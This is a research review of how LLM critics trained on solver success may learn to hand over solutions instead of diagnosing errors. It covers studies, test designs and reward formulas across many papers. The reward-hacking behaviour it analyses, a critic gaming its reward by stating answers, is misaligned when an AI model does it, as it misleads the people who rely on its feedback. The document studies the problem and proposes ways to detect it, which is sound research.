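A leakage penalty depends on the accuracy of its judge. Researchers can test a critic without a judge by giving its feedback to a held-out reviser, a model that the critic did not train with. If the feedback helps only the model that the critic trained with, the critic has probably learned to write feedback that suits that particular model. But this test does not detect critics that hand over solutions, because feedback such as "The answer is 47" helps any reviser that can copy a number.

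A critic that hands over correct solutions may even pass this test more easily than one that diagnoses errors. In the earlier comparison, diagnosis earned $d \cdot u$ and handover earned $s \cdot k$, where $u$ and $k$ depend on the reviser. Models differ a lot in how well they can use an explanation, but most can copy a solution. If $u$ drops from 0.6 to 0.3 with a new reviser, diagnosis falls from 0.30 to 0.15, while handover stays at about 0.38.

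A reviser stronger than the critic reveals more about whether the critic is handing over solutions. If the critic states an answer to every problem and the reviser always copies it, the reviser's accuracy will equal the critic's. A critic that solves 40% of problems would then raise a weaker reviser from 20% to 40%, but lower a stronger one from 60% to 40%. So if a critic improves a stronger reviser, the reviser can't be copying the critic's answer on every problem. The critic could still be handing over solutions only where it judges the attempt wrong.

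### Critics that transfer to new models

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained critics to advise an agent partway through a task and rewarded them for the agent's final success. On mathematics, after a few hundred training steps, the critic increasingly wrote complete solutions for the agent to follow. They don't report how often this happened, but it is direct evidence that rewarding solver success can lead a critic, and not just a tutor, to hand over solutions.

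They argue that a critic that hands over solutions will transfer poorly to other models. That is plausible for models that already solve the problems better than the critic does, but weaker models would still benefit from correct solutions.

The main experiments used search tasks, where the agent has to gather evidence before anyone can answer. A 4-billion-parameter critic trained with one small agent improved three larger agents it hadn't trained with by 9.3 to 13.2 percentage points when they searched a fixed set of passages, and by 0.8 to 6.2 points when they searched Wikipedia. In two printed examples from another search task, the critic gave the agent the exact title the question asked for. The agent had already found both titles, so the critic was mainly telling it to stop searching. Still, the examples show that a critic can transfer to new tasks while stating answers.

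Changing the reviser is a better way to expose habits that a critic developed with one training partner. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained three writing critics, each with a different reviser, then used each critic's feedback to create training examples for Qwen3-8B. The critic that had trained with Qwen3-8B raised that model's writing score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the critic trained with Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for the one trained with Llama-3.2-3B. The gains from the two unmatched critics were thus about 24% and 37% smaller. Those critics had also trained with smaller revisers, so the mismatch may not be the only cause.

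### CTRL with GPT-4o

Xie and colleagues trained the CTRL critic only with Qwen2.5-Coder, then tested it on programs written by GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of problems GPT-4o solved after one round of critique and revision.

| Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61 | 32.32 | 77.67 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.24 | 35.36 | 76.67 |
| GPT-4o itself | 20.97 | 34.82 | 77.41 |
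| CTRL | 23.03 | 33.39 | 77.83 |

On CodeContests, the trained critic helped GPT-4o, which solves 20.61% of the problems unaided, while the critic's starting model solves 7.88%. It is therefore very unlikely that the critic handed over a solution every time and GPT-4o copied it. But with the critic's feedback, GPT-4o repaired only about 6% of its failed programs. Handing over solutions could account for these repairs if the critic could solve that share of the problems itself, and Xie and colleagues do not report whether it could. About half of the trained critic's advantage over the untrained one came from leading GPT-4o to break fewer correct programs, possibly because the trained critic was better at judging whether a program was correct.

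On LiveCodeBench, training made the critic less useful to GPT-4o, which repaired programs for 3.93% of problems with the untrained critic and 2.14% with the trained one. When Qwen2.5-Coder was the reviser, training raised the final success rate on the same benchmark from 32.14% to 33.21%. We would expect this if the critic had learned to give advice that suits the model it trained with. The result is harder to explain if the critic was handing over correct solutions, which should have helped both models.

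The evidence is thin, though. The percentages imply 112 problems with five runs each, so the gap between the two critics with GPT-4o is about 11 programs out of 560. After five rounds of revision, the untrained critic still led, 35.54% to 34.11%.

This experiment also changed two things at once, because GPT-4o wrote both the first attempts and the revisions. The trained critic may have missed the kinds of mistakes GPT-4o makes, or GPT-4o may have made less use of the critic's advice. *LEDGE* (2026), a study of critics for generated images, shows that a new source of attempts can matter. A critic trained only on one generator's images improved results by 4.0 points on another generator's images, a smaller gain than on the first generator's images.

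Researchers can isolate the reviser's effect by giving different models the same attempt and critique. When Kim and colleagues did this, larger revisers followed the critiques more closely and improved the drafts more. When they replaced a small critic with a larger one, a judge rated the critiques more highly, but the revisions improved little on average.

### What the reviser would have achieved alone

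A revision can also succeed just because the model tried again. Cupiał and colleagues measured this by comparing plain retries with retries after feedback, either from the student itself or from the best of thirteen teachers for that student. The table shows students' average gain over their first attempt, in percentage points, when allowed up to ten attempts. Codeforces is a set of competitive-programming problems.

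| Task | Gain from plain retries | Gain from self-feedback | Gain with the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Plain retries gave students 43% to 56% of the gain they made with their best teacher. The true share may be higher, because Cupiał and colleagues picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results. On Codeforces and ARC-AGI1, the teacher also received a report from the automatic checker, so part of its advantage may come from passing on that information. CTRL's results with GPT-4o include no plain retries. The closest comparison is GPT-4o's critique of its own programs, which raised its CodeContests score by 0.36 points.

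Cupiał and colleagues also tested all 169 pairings of their thirteen models. The choice of student explained most of the variation in improvement, while the choice of teacher explained only 1% to 13%. The same models played both roles, so the difference can't be due to the teachers being less varied than the students.

A critic's score with a new reviser depends mostly on the reviser, so two critics can be compared only if they advise the same one. The choice of critic still mattered for a given reviser, with final accuracy averaging 9 to 16 points higher under the best critic than under the worst, depending on the task.

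In 30% to 41% of comparisons between teachers, the one that solved fewer problems on its first try helped the student more. This should happen less often if teachers helped mainly by handing over solutions. The result fits the low leakage rate in the same paper's audit, but none of these teachers had been trained on solver success.

### Tests that separate diagnosis from handover

One way to look for handover is to compare a critic's repairs with its own ability to solve the problems. Suppose the critic can solve a share $s'$ of the problems that the solver got wrong, and that plain retries would repair a share $b$ of the wrong attempts. If the critic helps only by handing over correct solutions, the share of attempts repaired should be at most about

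$$s' + (1 - s')\,b$$

With $s' = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, this limit is 28%. If the reviser repairs 40%, the critic must be contributing something besides complete solutions. A repair rate below the limit doesn't show whether the critic contributes anything else.

The estimate of $s'$ has to come from the trained critic. In experiments by Polezhaev and colleagues, a small agent answered 21.56% of questions alone and 46.88% with a trained critic that had started as a copy of it. When they trained the same model to answer the questions directly, it reached 49.69%, so the critic could have acquired a similar ability during its own training. The agent's improvement therefore doesn't establish that the critic helped with questions the critic could not answer itself.

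A single attempt can also greatly underestimate $s'$. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the teachers that Cupiał and colleagues tested, solved about 10% of the Omni-MATH problems at first, but 63% within ten attempts when it commented on its own work.

Another test is to give the reviser only the final answer from the critique. If that answer works as well as the full critique, the explanation added nothing to the revision's success. For CTRL, researchers could give the reviser the analysis and the suggestions separately. In the union-find example, the suggestions alone would probably have been enough.

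A common control is to give the reviser a critique of a different problem, but this doesn't distinguish diagnosing errors from handing over a solution. In the writing experiments by Kim and colleagues, the right critique raised the score by 2.78 points, a critique of a different text by 0.55, and revision without a critique by 0.97, so the content of the critique mattered. But a solution is as specific to its problem as a diagnosis, so handing one over would produce the same pattern.

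Researchers can also test only on problems that the critic fails to solve in any of many independent attempts. The critic is then unlikely to have a correct answer to hand over, so any gain beyond what the reviser gets by retrying without a critique probably comes from something else. The critic could still hand over part of a solution, for example by naming the right algorithm without being able to program it.

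### A sibling problem with the same fault

A more direct test is to reuse the feedback on a different problem where the solver has made the same mistake. Suppose the solver is asked how many integers from 1 to 200 are divisible by 4 or 6. It adds the 50 multiples of 4 to the 33 multiples of 6 and answers 83. This counts the 16 multiples of 12 twice, so the right answer is 67. The reviser gets this attempt and the feedback the critic wrote about the original problem, where the right answer was 47.

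On this sibling problem, "The answer is 47" is useless, and "Subtract 6 from your total" leads to the wrong answer, 77. "You counted some numbers twice" still helps, but so does the recipe of adding the two counts and subtracting the number of multiples of both. The test therefore detects answers and fixes that work only once, but not general methods.

A second sibling problem can distinguish a critique that gives a recipe from one that explains the error. The solver must count the integers from 1 to 200 that are divisible by 4 or 6 but not by both, and it again answers 83. The right answer is now 51, because the 16 shared multiples should not count at all.

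| Feedback on the original problem | First sibling (answer 67) | Second sibling (answer 51) |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 47." | No help | No help |
| "Subtract 6 from your total." | Leads to 77 | Leads to 77 |
| The recipe | Leads to 67 | Leads to 67, which is wrong |
| "You counted some numbers twice." | Points to the fault | Points to the fault |

The test can be unfair to precise diagnoses. "The sum counts the multiples of 15 twice" explains the original error better than the vaguer version, but 15 is the wrong number for the sibling problem. A reviser might treat 15 as 3 times 5, multiply 4 by 6 in the same way, subtract the eight multiples of 24, and wrongly answer 75.

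Macina and colleagues used a similar test, in which a student solved a variant of the problem with the tutor's messages hidden. Their student had to learn something from the conversation, whereas the reviser here can still read the feedback. Sibling problems are easy to write for simple arithmetic, but for programs each one needs a new task and an attempt with the same bug.

### Scoring critiques that leak separately

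Researchers can also separate the two kinds of help when they analyse the results. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* describes a way to do this for explanations of a model's answers. It first sorts explanations by the leakage test described earlier, in which a second model, the simulator, tries to predict the answer from the explanation alone. It then calculates how much explanations improve the simulator's accuracy within each group and averages the two results:

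$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{LAS}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Each term is the simulator's accuracy with the question and the explanation, minus its accuracy with the question alone. The groups count equally regardless of size. A simple average would mostly measure the explanations that leak the answer, which made up about 85% of human explanations on one dataset and 97% on the other.

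For critiques, the corresponding gain is the revision's success rate minus the success rate of a plain retry. A critique could count as leaking if a weak model can solve the problem from the critique without seeing the attempt. Suppose plain retries fix 20% of 1,000 wrong attempts. The critic writes 800 leaking critiques, which lead to correct revisions 90% of the time, and 200 non-leaking ones, which do so 25% of the time. The overall gain is 57 points. The gain is 70 points for leaking critiques and 5 for non-leaking ones, so the adjusted score, which is the average of the two, is 37.5. The 5-point gain is the most useful figure for judging diagnosis.

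The non-leaking group may also contain the harder problems, since a critic can state correct answers only to problems it can solve. Errors in sorting the critiques would make the result even less clear. Three of the paper's researchers checked 600 examples and found that the simulator had missed 20% of the explanations they considered leaking and flagged 26% of the others. A weak model would also put some genuine diagnoses in the leaking group, for the same reasons it would flag them when used as a detector.

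The same idea can provide a training reward without a leakage judge. In the paper, the reward rises when the simulator succeeds with the question and the explanation, and falls when it succeeds with the explanation alone. Training one model on this reward reduced leakage from 85.6% to 75.2%. But the adjusted score changed by a statistically significant amount in only one of four comparisons, so there is little evidence that the remaining content became more informative.

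### Can a critic help with a problem it cannot solve?

Finding a fault can be much easier than solving the problem. In the earlier example of a program that counts substrings, a critic could trace the program on the string "1", see that it returns 2 instead of 1, and conclude that it counts something twice. The critic would not need to know an efficient way to count substrings correctly.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) tested whether weak models can guide stronger ones. On 60 AIME problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 40% alone and Qwen3-8B solved 71.7%. After Qwen3-8B revised its solutions once in response to the weaker model's criticism, it solved 75.0%, or two more problems. With another pair of models, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on the science questions in GPQA and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow explicit instructions.

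These results don't show that the critic helped with problems it couldn't solve. Jin and colleagues compared the revisions with fresh answers, not with revisions made without a critique, so some of the gain may come from the second pass. The weak model may also have known the answers to the two extra AIME problems, since it solved 44 of the 60 at least once in sixteen tries. Separate results for the other 16 would be much more informative, but the paper doesn't report them.

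One of the experiments offers a clue about handover. Jin and colleagues reused one randomly chosen critique for several attempts at the same problem. A critique that gives the correct answer should help with any attempt, whereas a diagnosis may help only with the attempt it describes. On GPQA, at least one of four revisions was right for 77.3% of questions when each attempt had its own critique, 72.2% when all four shared one, and 74.8% when there was no critique.

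This suggests that most of the critiques did not simply state correct answers. However, sharing a critique also makes the revisions more alike, which lowers the chance that at least one is right. On IFEval, sharing lowered performance much less (83.0% with sharing against 84.6% without), probably because a reminder of a missed instruction is useful for any attempt.

Jin and colleagues also used the answer key to select critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reusing these raised the GPQA figure to 80.3%, which they take as a sign that good critiques give guidance that transfers between attempts. But a critique that stated the right answer would transfer just as well. Reusing critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one lowered the figure to 68.2%, so a weak critic can also do harm.

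Xie and colleagues conclude from a small experiment with untrained critics that a critic weaker than its solver usually makes the results worse. But in their table, only one of the three pairs with a weaker critic did worse than the solver alone, by about 9%. Another matched the solver, and the third did 30% better. These critics also saw the results of running the program, which can reveal a bug to a model that could not have written a correct program itself.

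## What does solver success alone teach a critic, and does rewarding correct diagnosis change it?

Testing a finished critic with new revisers shows how well its feedback works, but not what it learned in training. Before designing the two-stage method of *Critique-RL*, Xi et al. tracked critics during training on solver success alone. The critics became more helpful but didn't learn to reliably tell right attempts from wrong ones. Several methods also reward the critic for judging attempts correctly, and one rewards feedback that identifies a real weakness.

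### Helping without judging

Xi et al. used Qwen2.5-3B as both critic and solver, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They taught the solver to follow critiques faithfully, then kept it fixed. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the critic to imitate critiques that had led to correct revisions. This selection could already favour critiques that hand over solutions, because a critique that states the right answer is likely to lead to a correct revision.

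They then tried the three rewards described earlier. Plain solver success and the version that subtracts the correctness of the first attempt both made the critic too cautious. It encouraged the reviser to keep its answers, so the reviser spoiled fewer right solutions but didn't repair many more wrong ones. The third reward, which favours repairs, made the critic too aggressive, so the reviser repaired more solutions but still spoiled right ones.

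The sizes of the rewards probably explain the difference. The solver gets about 66% of GSM8K problems right at first, so a critic trained on solver success can collect most of the reward by approving everything. With the third reward, spoiling a right attempt loses the critic only a fifth as much reward as failing to repair a wrong one. Xi et al. did not test this explanation, but they found that in all three runs the critic got better at judging one kind of attempt, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

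This gap between helping and judging is only indirect evidence about handover, because Xi et al. did not check whether the critiques contained solutions. A cautious critic probably hands over very little, because it mostly leaves attempts alone. The aggressive critic's extra repairs could have come from stated answers or from good diagnoses. The poor verdicts are slight evidence against one form of handover, in which the critic solves every problem and compares its answer with the attempt's. Such a critic's verdict would be right whenever its own answer was right.

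### Rewarding the verdict first

The first stage of *Critique-RL* rewards only the verdict. The critic judges each step and then the final answer, but only the judgment of the final answer counts. The reward, $r_{\text{dis}}$, is 1 if that judgment is correct and 0 otherwise. The second stage adds solver success:

$$r = R(y) + \beta_1\, r_{\text{dis}}$$

It also penalises the critic for drifting from its behaviour at the end of the first stage. The paper gives $\beta_1$ as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, so the verdict's weight is unclear. Each stage lasted 500 steps.

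The table shows results on MATH, a set of competition problems, with the critic and solver built from the same model. Xi et al. trained the solver-success critic with their own version of CTRL's method.

| Critic's training | 3B: correct after revision | 3B: correct verdicts | 7B: correct after revision | 7B: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – | 45.7% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
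| Solver success | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Verdict only (first stage) | 45.9% | 78.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 85.2% |

The 3B critic trained on solver success and the one trained on verdicts were almost equally helpful, although their verdict accuracy differed by more than nine points. A critic can therefore improve revisions a good deal without judging attempts well, and better judgment doesn't necessarily improve revisions further. In a published example, the critic correctly rejects a solution after the first stage, but its poor suggestion leads to another wrong answer. After the second stage, its suggestion leads to the right answer.

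Further training on solver success can also make a critic's verdicts less accurate. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the 3B critic gave correct verdicts on 68.2% of attempts after the first stage. When Xi et al. removed the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second stage, verdict accuracy fell to 61.6%. With both included, it rose to 69.9%. AQuA has only 254 test questions, so the fall is about 17 verdicts, but the same change also lowered verdict accuracy on MATH by one point.

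The weakness is clearest with a stronger solver. Xi et al. used 7B critics to advise Qwen2.5-72B, which got 79.1% of the problems right on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. The solver-success critic gave correct verdicts on 79.4% of these attempts. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions, the solver got 21.4% right and 21.1% of the critic's verdicts were correct. A critic that approved every attempt would have scored almost the same on both tests. The two-stage critic did much better, at 89.2% and 46.6%, but rejecting every attempt on TheoremQA would have scored about 79%.

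Accuracy sometimes rose after revision even when most of the critic's verdicts were wrong. With a different solver, which reasons at length, accuracy on TheoremQA rose from 21.6% to 29.0% after feedback from the solver-success critic, whose verdicts were right only 21.3% of the time. The two-stage critic's verdicts were right 51.1% of the time, but accuracy after revision was only slightly higher, at 30.4%. Xi et al. did not test a second attempt without feedback, so much of the improvement might have come from trying again.

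They also asked GPT-4o to assess 600 critiques that had led the reviser to repair a wrong answer. It judged 96.2% of the verdicts correct and rated 93.3% of the critiques as high quality. This is weak evidence that the critiques diagnosed errors, because the sample included only successes and the assessment did not cover whether a critique handed over the solution. By GPT-4o's judgment, about 23 critiques had the wrong verdict and still led to a correct revision.

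Combining the two rewards also helps outside mathematics. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trained critics for generated websites and found that teaching judgment first and adding helpfulness later worked better than rewarding either alone.

### RefCritic's two rewards

Tang and colleagues found a similar gap when they first trained *RefCritic* by imitation. On AIME 2025 problems, the verdict accuracy of a critic based on Qwen2.5-14B rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Only 14.4% of first attempts were right, so if the test included right and wrong attempts in that proportion, a critic that rejected every attempt would have been correct about 86% of the time. Tang and colleagues also found that many correct verdicts were based on flawed or superficial reasoning.

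They then used reinforcement learning with two rewards. Let $v = 1$ if the first attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat{v}$ be the critic's verdict. The reviser writes $m = 8$ revisions, $y_1$ to $y_m$, and the critic receives

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\hat{v} = v] + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[v = \hat{v} = 0] \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} R(y_i)$$

The first term rewards a correct verdict. The second term is the share of revisions that succeed, counted only when the attempt was wrong and the critic rejected it. Training ran for 600 steps with the verdict term alone ($\lambda = 0$), then 300 steps with both terms ($\lambda = 1$).

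Accuracy after revision on AIME 2025 rose from 18.5% to 21.2% after the refinement reward was added. A control run without that reward shows that part of the gain came from longer training.

| Qwen critic's training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Then more training on verdict alone | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

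On AIME 2025, the refinement reward therefore accounts for about 1.6 of the 2.7 points. The exam has only 30 problems, but the other two columns show similar benefits. With the refinement reward added to its training, a second critic, based on a model that already reasons at length, gained 1.2 points on AIME 2025 but lost 0.7 on AIME 2024 and 0.1 on OlympiadBench. Tang and colleagues ran no control for that critic.

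Training on verdicts alone also led to more repairs, although it didn't reward them. The share of correct answers rose from 14.4% on first attempts to 18.5% after revision, so at least 4.1% of attempts must have been wrong and then repaired. To judge attempts better, the critic may have learned to find errors, solve the problems, or both.

### Does finding the faulty step show diagnosis?

ProcessBench tests whether a critic can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. The *RefCritic* models did well on it, although their training used no labels for individual steps. The Qwen critic scored 68.0 out of 100, up from 49.7 before training, and the critic based on the reasoning model scored 77.1, up from 68.8. This is good evidence that training improved their ability to find errors, but there are three reasons to doubt that the refinement reward taught them to diagnose.

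Tang and colleagues report ProcessBench results only for the finished critics, so the improvement could have come entirely from the verdict reward. Better verdicts alone can raise the score, because it combines performance on wrong solutions with performance on right ones, where the critic only has to report that there is no error. ProcessBench also checks which step the critic marks as faulty, but not its explanation. A critic could find that step by solving the problem itself and looking for the first disagreement, then explain the error badly or not at all.

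*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a way to check, without step labels, whether a critic has located the error in a failed solution. A model continues the solution from just before the flagged step, and again from just after it. If the flagged step contains the error, the model should succeed less often when it continues from after that step. Writing out the answer would not help a critic pass, because the test uses only the position of the step. But the test wouldn't show whether the critic understood the error.

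The verdict reward also credits critiques whose intermediate steps are wrong but whose final judgment is right, as *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out. To address this, the paper has the model revise its answer several times and bases the reward on how many revisions succeed. That may filter out some bad reasoning, but it restores the incentive to hand over the solution.

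### What these rewards let through

SCOP, a method that Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, developed for mathematics, trains one model to solve problems, critique its solutions and correct them. If $m$ of $n$ corrections succeed, the critique receives

$$r = \frac{m}{n} + h(c)$$

Here $h(c)$ is −1 for a "hallucinated" critique and 0 otherwise. A critique counts as hallucinated if it faults a correct solution or finds no error in a wrong one, so the penalty depends only on the verdict. A critique that correctly rejects a solution but gives a false reason is not penalized. Removing the shaped reward for critiques lowered average accuracy from 78.4% to 73.2% for a model based on Qwen2.5-7B.

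The counting problem shows what these methods would reward. Suppose the reviser succeeds 60% of the time after a diagnosis and 95% of the time after reading the answer. The table gives the average reward for four critiques of the wrong answer 53, with $\beta_1 = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1$, leaving out the drift penalties.

| Critique | Solver success | *Critique-RL*, second stage | *RefCritic* | SCOP |
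|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong. The sum counts the multiples of 15 twice." | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| "Wrong. 33 + 20 − 6 = 47." | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| "Wrong. You missed a multiple of 3, so the answer is 47." | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
| "Correct. The answer is 47." | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.05 |

The verdict terms lower the reward for the last critique, which approves a wrong attempt. But they add the same amount to the other three, so the two handovers still earn 0.35 more than the diagnosis. In group-relative training, when all the critiques of an attempt have the right verdict, that shared amount cancels out and only solver success distinguishes them.

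In an example printed by Bao and colleagues, a critique both diagnoses the error and hands over the solution. The problem defines $f(x) = 3/(2-x)$ and $g(x) = 1/f^{-1}(x) + 9$, and asks for $g(3)$. The attempt simplifies a fraction to $x^2/(2x-3)$ and gets 12. The critique correctly says that the solver multiplied by $x$ twice in step 3, then gives the right expression, $x/(2x-3)$, and the correct answer, 10. The diagnosis is good, but a critique that only rejected the attempt and stated the answer would have earned the same reward, provided the corrections succeeded as often.

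The same critique calls two steps correct "in both solutions", although the problem and attempt contain only one solution. The phrase probably comes from the examples used to start training, because a larger model wrote them while comparing each attempt with a reference solution.

*ReCrit* uses a finer reward for the outcome of a revision, giving 1 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −1 for spoiling a right one and −0.1 for staying wrong. It trains the model that receives criticism, not a critic, and the criticism comes from templates that contain nothing about the problem. The model has no solution to copy, so the results can't show whether the reward discourages critics from handing over solutions.

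A reward that distinguishes the four outcomes can help a model respond to criticism. When Qwen3.5-9B was rewarded for the final answer alone, its score rose by an average of 0.17 points from first to second answer, barely more than the 0.11 points before training. Distinguishing the four outcomes raised the gain to 4.21 points: correcting wrong answers added 7.54 points, and changing correct answers to wrong ones lost 3.33. Later additions, including a separate step that decides the final answer, brought the gain to 8.97 points.

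The same reward would do little for a critic trained like CTRL's. CTRL compares eight critiques of a single attempt, so the rewards in each comparison can only be 1 or −0.1 if the attempt was wrong, and 0.6 or −1 if it was right. After CTRL subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, either pair gives the same advantages as 1 and 0. Distinguishing the four outcomes can matter in *ReCrit* because it compares different first attempts at the same question.

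### Rewarding a weakness that the reviser fixes

Kim and colleagues come closer to rewarding diagnosis directly. Their August 2026 method, TAIScore, trains critics for creative writing and research reports. A judge model reads the task, the first draft, the critique and the revision. It scores the critique's quality, how closely the revision follows it, whether the targeted aspect improves, and whether the critique and revision stay faithful to the task. It then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which the critic receives as its reward.

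The judge has instructions to give low scores if the critique is vague or false, or if the revision improves for unrelated reasons. This addresses a weakness of rewarding solver success, which gives the critic credit even when the reviser ignores its feedback and succeeds alone.

Kim and colleagues compared this reward with two simpler ones, using the same drafts and reviser. The critic trained with the combined reward raised the writing score by 2.78 points, compared with 2.11 for one rewarded only for better revisions and 1.90 for one rewarded only for the quality of its critiques. An untrained critic raised the score by 1.49 points, despite having 120 billion parameters to the trained critics' 8 billion.

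The reward depends on the judge, gpt-oss-120B, so Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, four for each of 200 tasks. The two judges agreed on a top-scoring critique for 89.5% of the tasks, which makes it less likely that the reward reflects one model's quirks. The judges could still share a bias, and neither was told to penalise critiques that supply the revised text. The only safeguard against this is the critic's prompt, which forbids it to rewrite the response.

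In the counting problem, TAIScore should give a low score to "You missed a multiple of 3, so the answer is 47", because the stated weakness is false. None of the verdict rewards penalizes a critique for this. But "The sum counts the multiples of 15 twice, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47" names a real weakness, and the reviser can easily follow it and improve the targeted step. It would probably score higher on average than the diagnosis alone, because the revision would succeed more often. TAIScore therefore encourages the critic to diagnose the error, but may also encourage adding the solution.

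Rewarding a critic for how closely the reviser follows its critique could strengthen that incentive. In one example, a larger critic suggested a coordinated redesign of a martial-arts story, including its symbolism, climax and ending, while a smaller critic asked for local changes, such as adding a rival. The judge scored the larger critic's feedback higher, 9.00 to 8.33, but the reviser followed it far less closely, with an adherence score of 3.50 compared with 8.75 for the smaller critic's. This reward encourages a critic to suggest changes its reviser can carry out, and the easiest is to paste in a finished paragraph. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often their critics supplied such text.

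### What the critic learns by handing over solutions

If a critic always hands over the solution, its reward rises mainly when it solves more problems correctly. Training then teaches it to solve problems, and perhaps to recognise when its own answer is reliable. It gets no extra reward for understanding the solver's attempt unless that helps it find the answer. This follows from how the reward works, but the studies of solver success discussed here do not report how well their critics could solve problems alone before and after training.

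Related experiments show that training a model to critique can make it better at solving problems without making it a dependable critic. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, a less noisy critique reward improved both Qwen2.5-7B's critiques and its own solutions, even when training involved only critiques. *Critique-Coder* (2025) found that adding critique training made a model better at programming, but not at checking finished programs. When the model wrote ten programs for each problem, critiqued each one 64 times and chose the program with the most approvals, its results did not improve. Neither experiment trained a critic to hand over solutions.

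Because such a critic can't help much beyond the problems it can solve, it also becomes less useful as solvers improve. Suppose a solver fails 40 of 100 problems, and the critic can solve 15 of those 40. If a newer solver solves 12 of those 15 unaided, the critic can repair only three of the original failures, leaving aside successful retries, even though it is as capable as before.

Some results are consistent with such a limit. In SCOP, self-critique raised the accuracy of the Qwen-based model by 17.6% on medium-difficulty problems but by 9.3% on the hardest, and Bao and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the model's limited ability. When Xi et al. paired their 7B critics with the 72B solver, the solver-success critic raised accuracy on MATH-500 by only 0.26 points and the two-stage critic by 1.20. But hard problems and strong solvers also make errors harder to find, so a critic that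 only diagnosed errors could show the same pattern.

One comparison suggests that a critic can contribute more than an improved ability to solve. Xi et al. used reinforcement learning to train a 7B solver directly on mathematics problems. It reached 49.8% on MATH, and 56.8% with a majority vote over twelve answers. The fixed solver with the two-stage critic reached 58.4% after a single revision. The critic could still have handed over some solutions, since reaching that score only required repairing about a quarter of the wrong attempts without spoiling many right ones. Its accurate verdicts would have helped protect the right ones, because the reviser could use them to decide which answers to leave alone.

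## What happens to the model that is given the solution, and when is giving it justified?

A critic's solution can help the reviser get the current problem right, or it can help train the reviser to solve later problems without feedback. For the current problem, a correct fix may be the best feedback, because the reviser only has to apply it. Testing whether a solution helps with later problems requires training the reviser with the feedback, then removing the feedback and measuring what the reviser can still do. In several experiments from 2026 that did this, bare answers were much worse training material than explanations or worked solutions.

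### Learning from a correction

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2026, reports the most direct experiment. It extends on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes solutions and a stronger teacher model scores every token. Training moves the student's probability for each token toward the teacher's.

This works poorly once the student has made a mistake, because the teacher tends to build on the mistake instead of correcting it. The researchers tested this on 85 wrong student solutions to problems that the teacher could usually solve. The teacher reached the right answer 82% of the time when it started from scratch, but only 29% of the time when it had to continue the student's work from near the end. It could still point out errors when asked to, and the paper's method, CriticOPD, uses this ability.

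The student writes a solution that doesn't match the answer key. The teacher, which can see the reference answer, writes a critique that explains each error and how to fix it. The teacher is told not to reveal the answer, but a program adds it to the end of the critique. The student keeps its solution through the paragraph with the last error, reads the feedback, and rewrites the rest.

Training then uses only the rewritten part. The teacher scores it with the feedback in view, but the student's own probabilities are those it would assign without the feedback. If $h_t$ is the problem and everything written before token $y_t$, and $c$ is the feedback, the token's advantage is

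$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid h_t, c) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. A token that begins to correct the mistake is likely for a teacher that has read about the mistake and less likely for a student that hasn't. Its advantage is therefore positive, and the student learns to make the correction when nobody has pointed out the error.

A Qwen3-1.7B student averaged 54.7% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after CriticOPD and 50.1% after ordinary distillation, over three training runs each. The student received no feedback during these tests. To find out which part of the feedback mattered, the researchers trained more students with parts of it removed or replaced.

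| Feedback the student saw while rewriting | Accuracy without feedback | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Critique and answer | 54.57% | – |
| Critique only | 53.72% | −0.85 |
| Generic message | 53.11% | −1.46 |
| Answer only | 48.67% | −5.90 |
| None (ordinary distillation) | 50.18% | −4.39 |

Each row comes from a single training run, and differences below about 0.5 points could be chance. A student that rewrote its solutions seeing only the answer ended up worse than one that received no feedback, by a margin far larger than that. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the rewrite reaches the given answer without a corrected derivation, so the student learns to state answers instead of the reasoning that leads to them.

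Another result in the paper fits this explanation. When only the teacher saw the answer and the student wrote its solutions without it, accuracy rose by 0.9 points over ordinary distillation. So the harm seems to come from having the student write towards an answer it already knows. The answer also did no visible harm when it followed a critique, and may have helped slightly.

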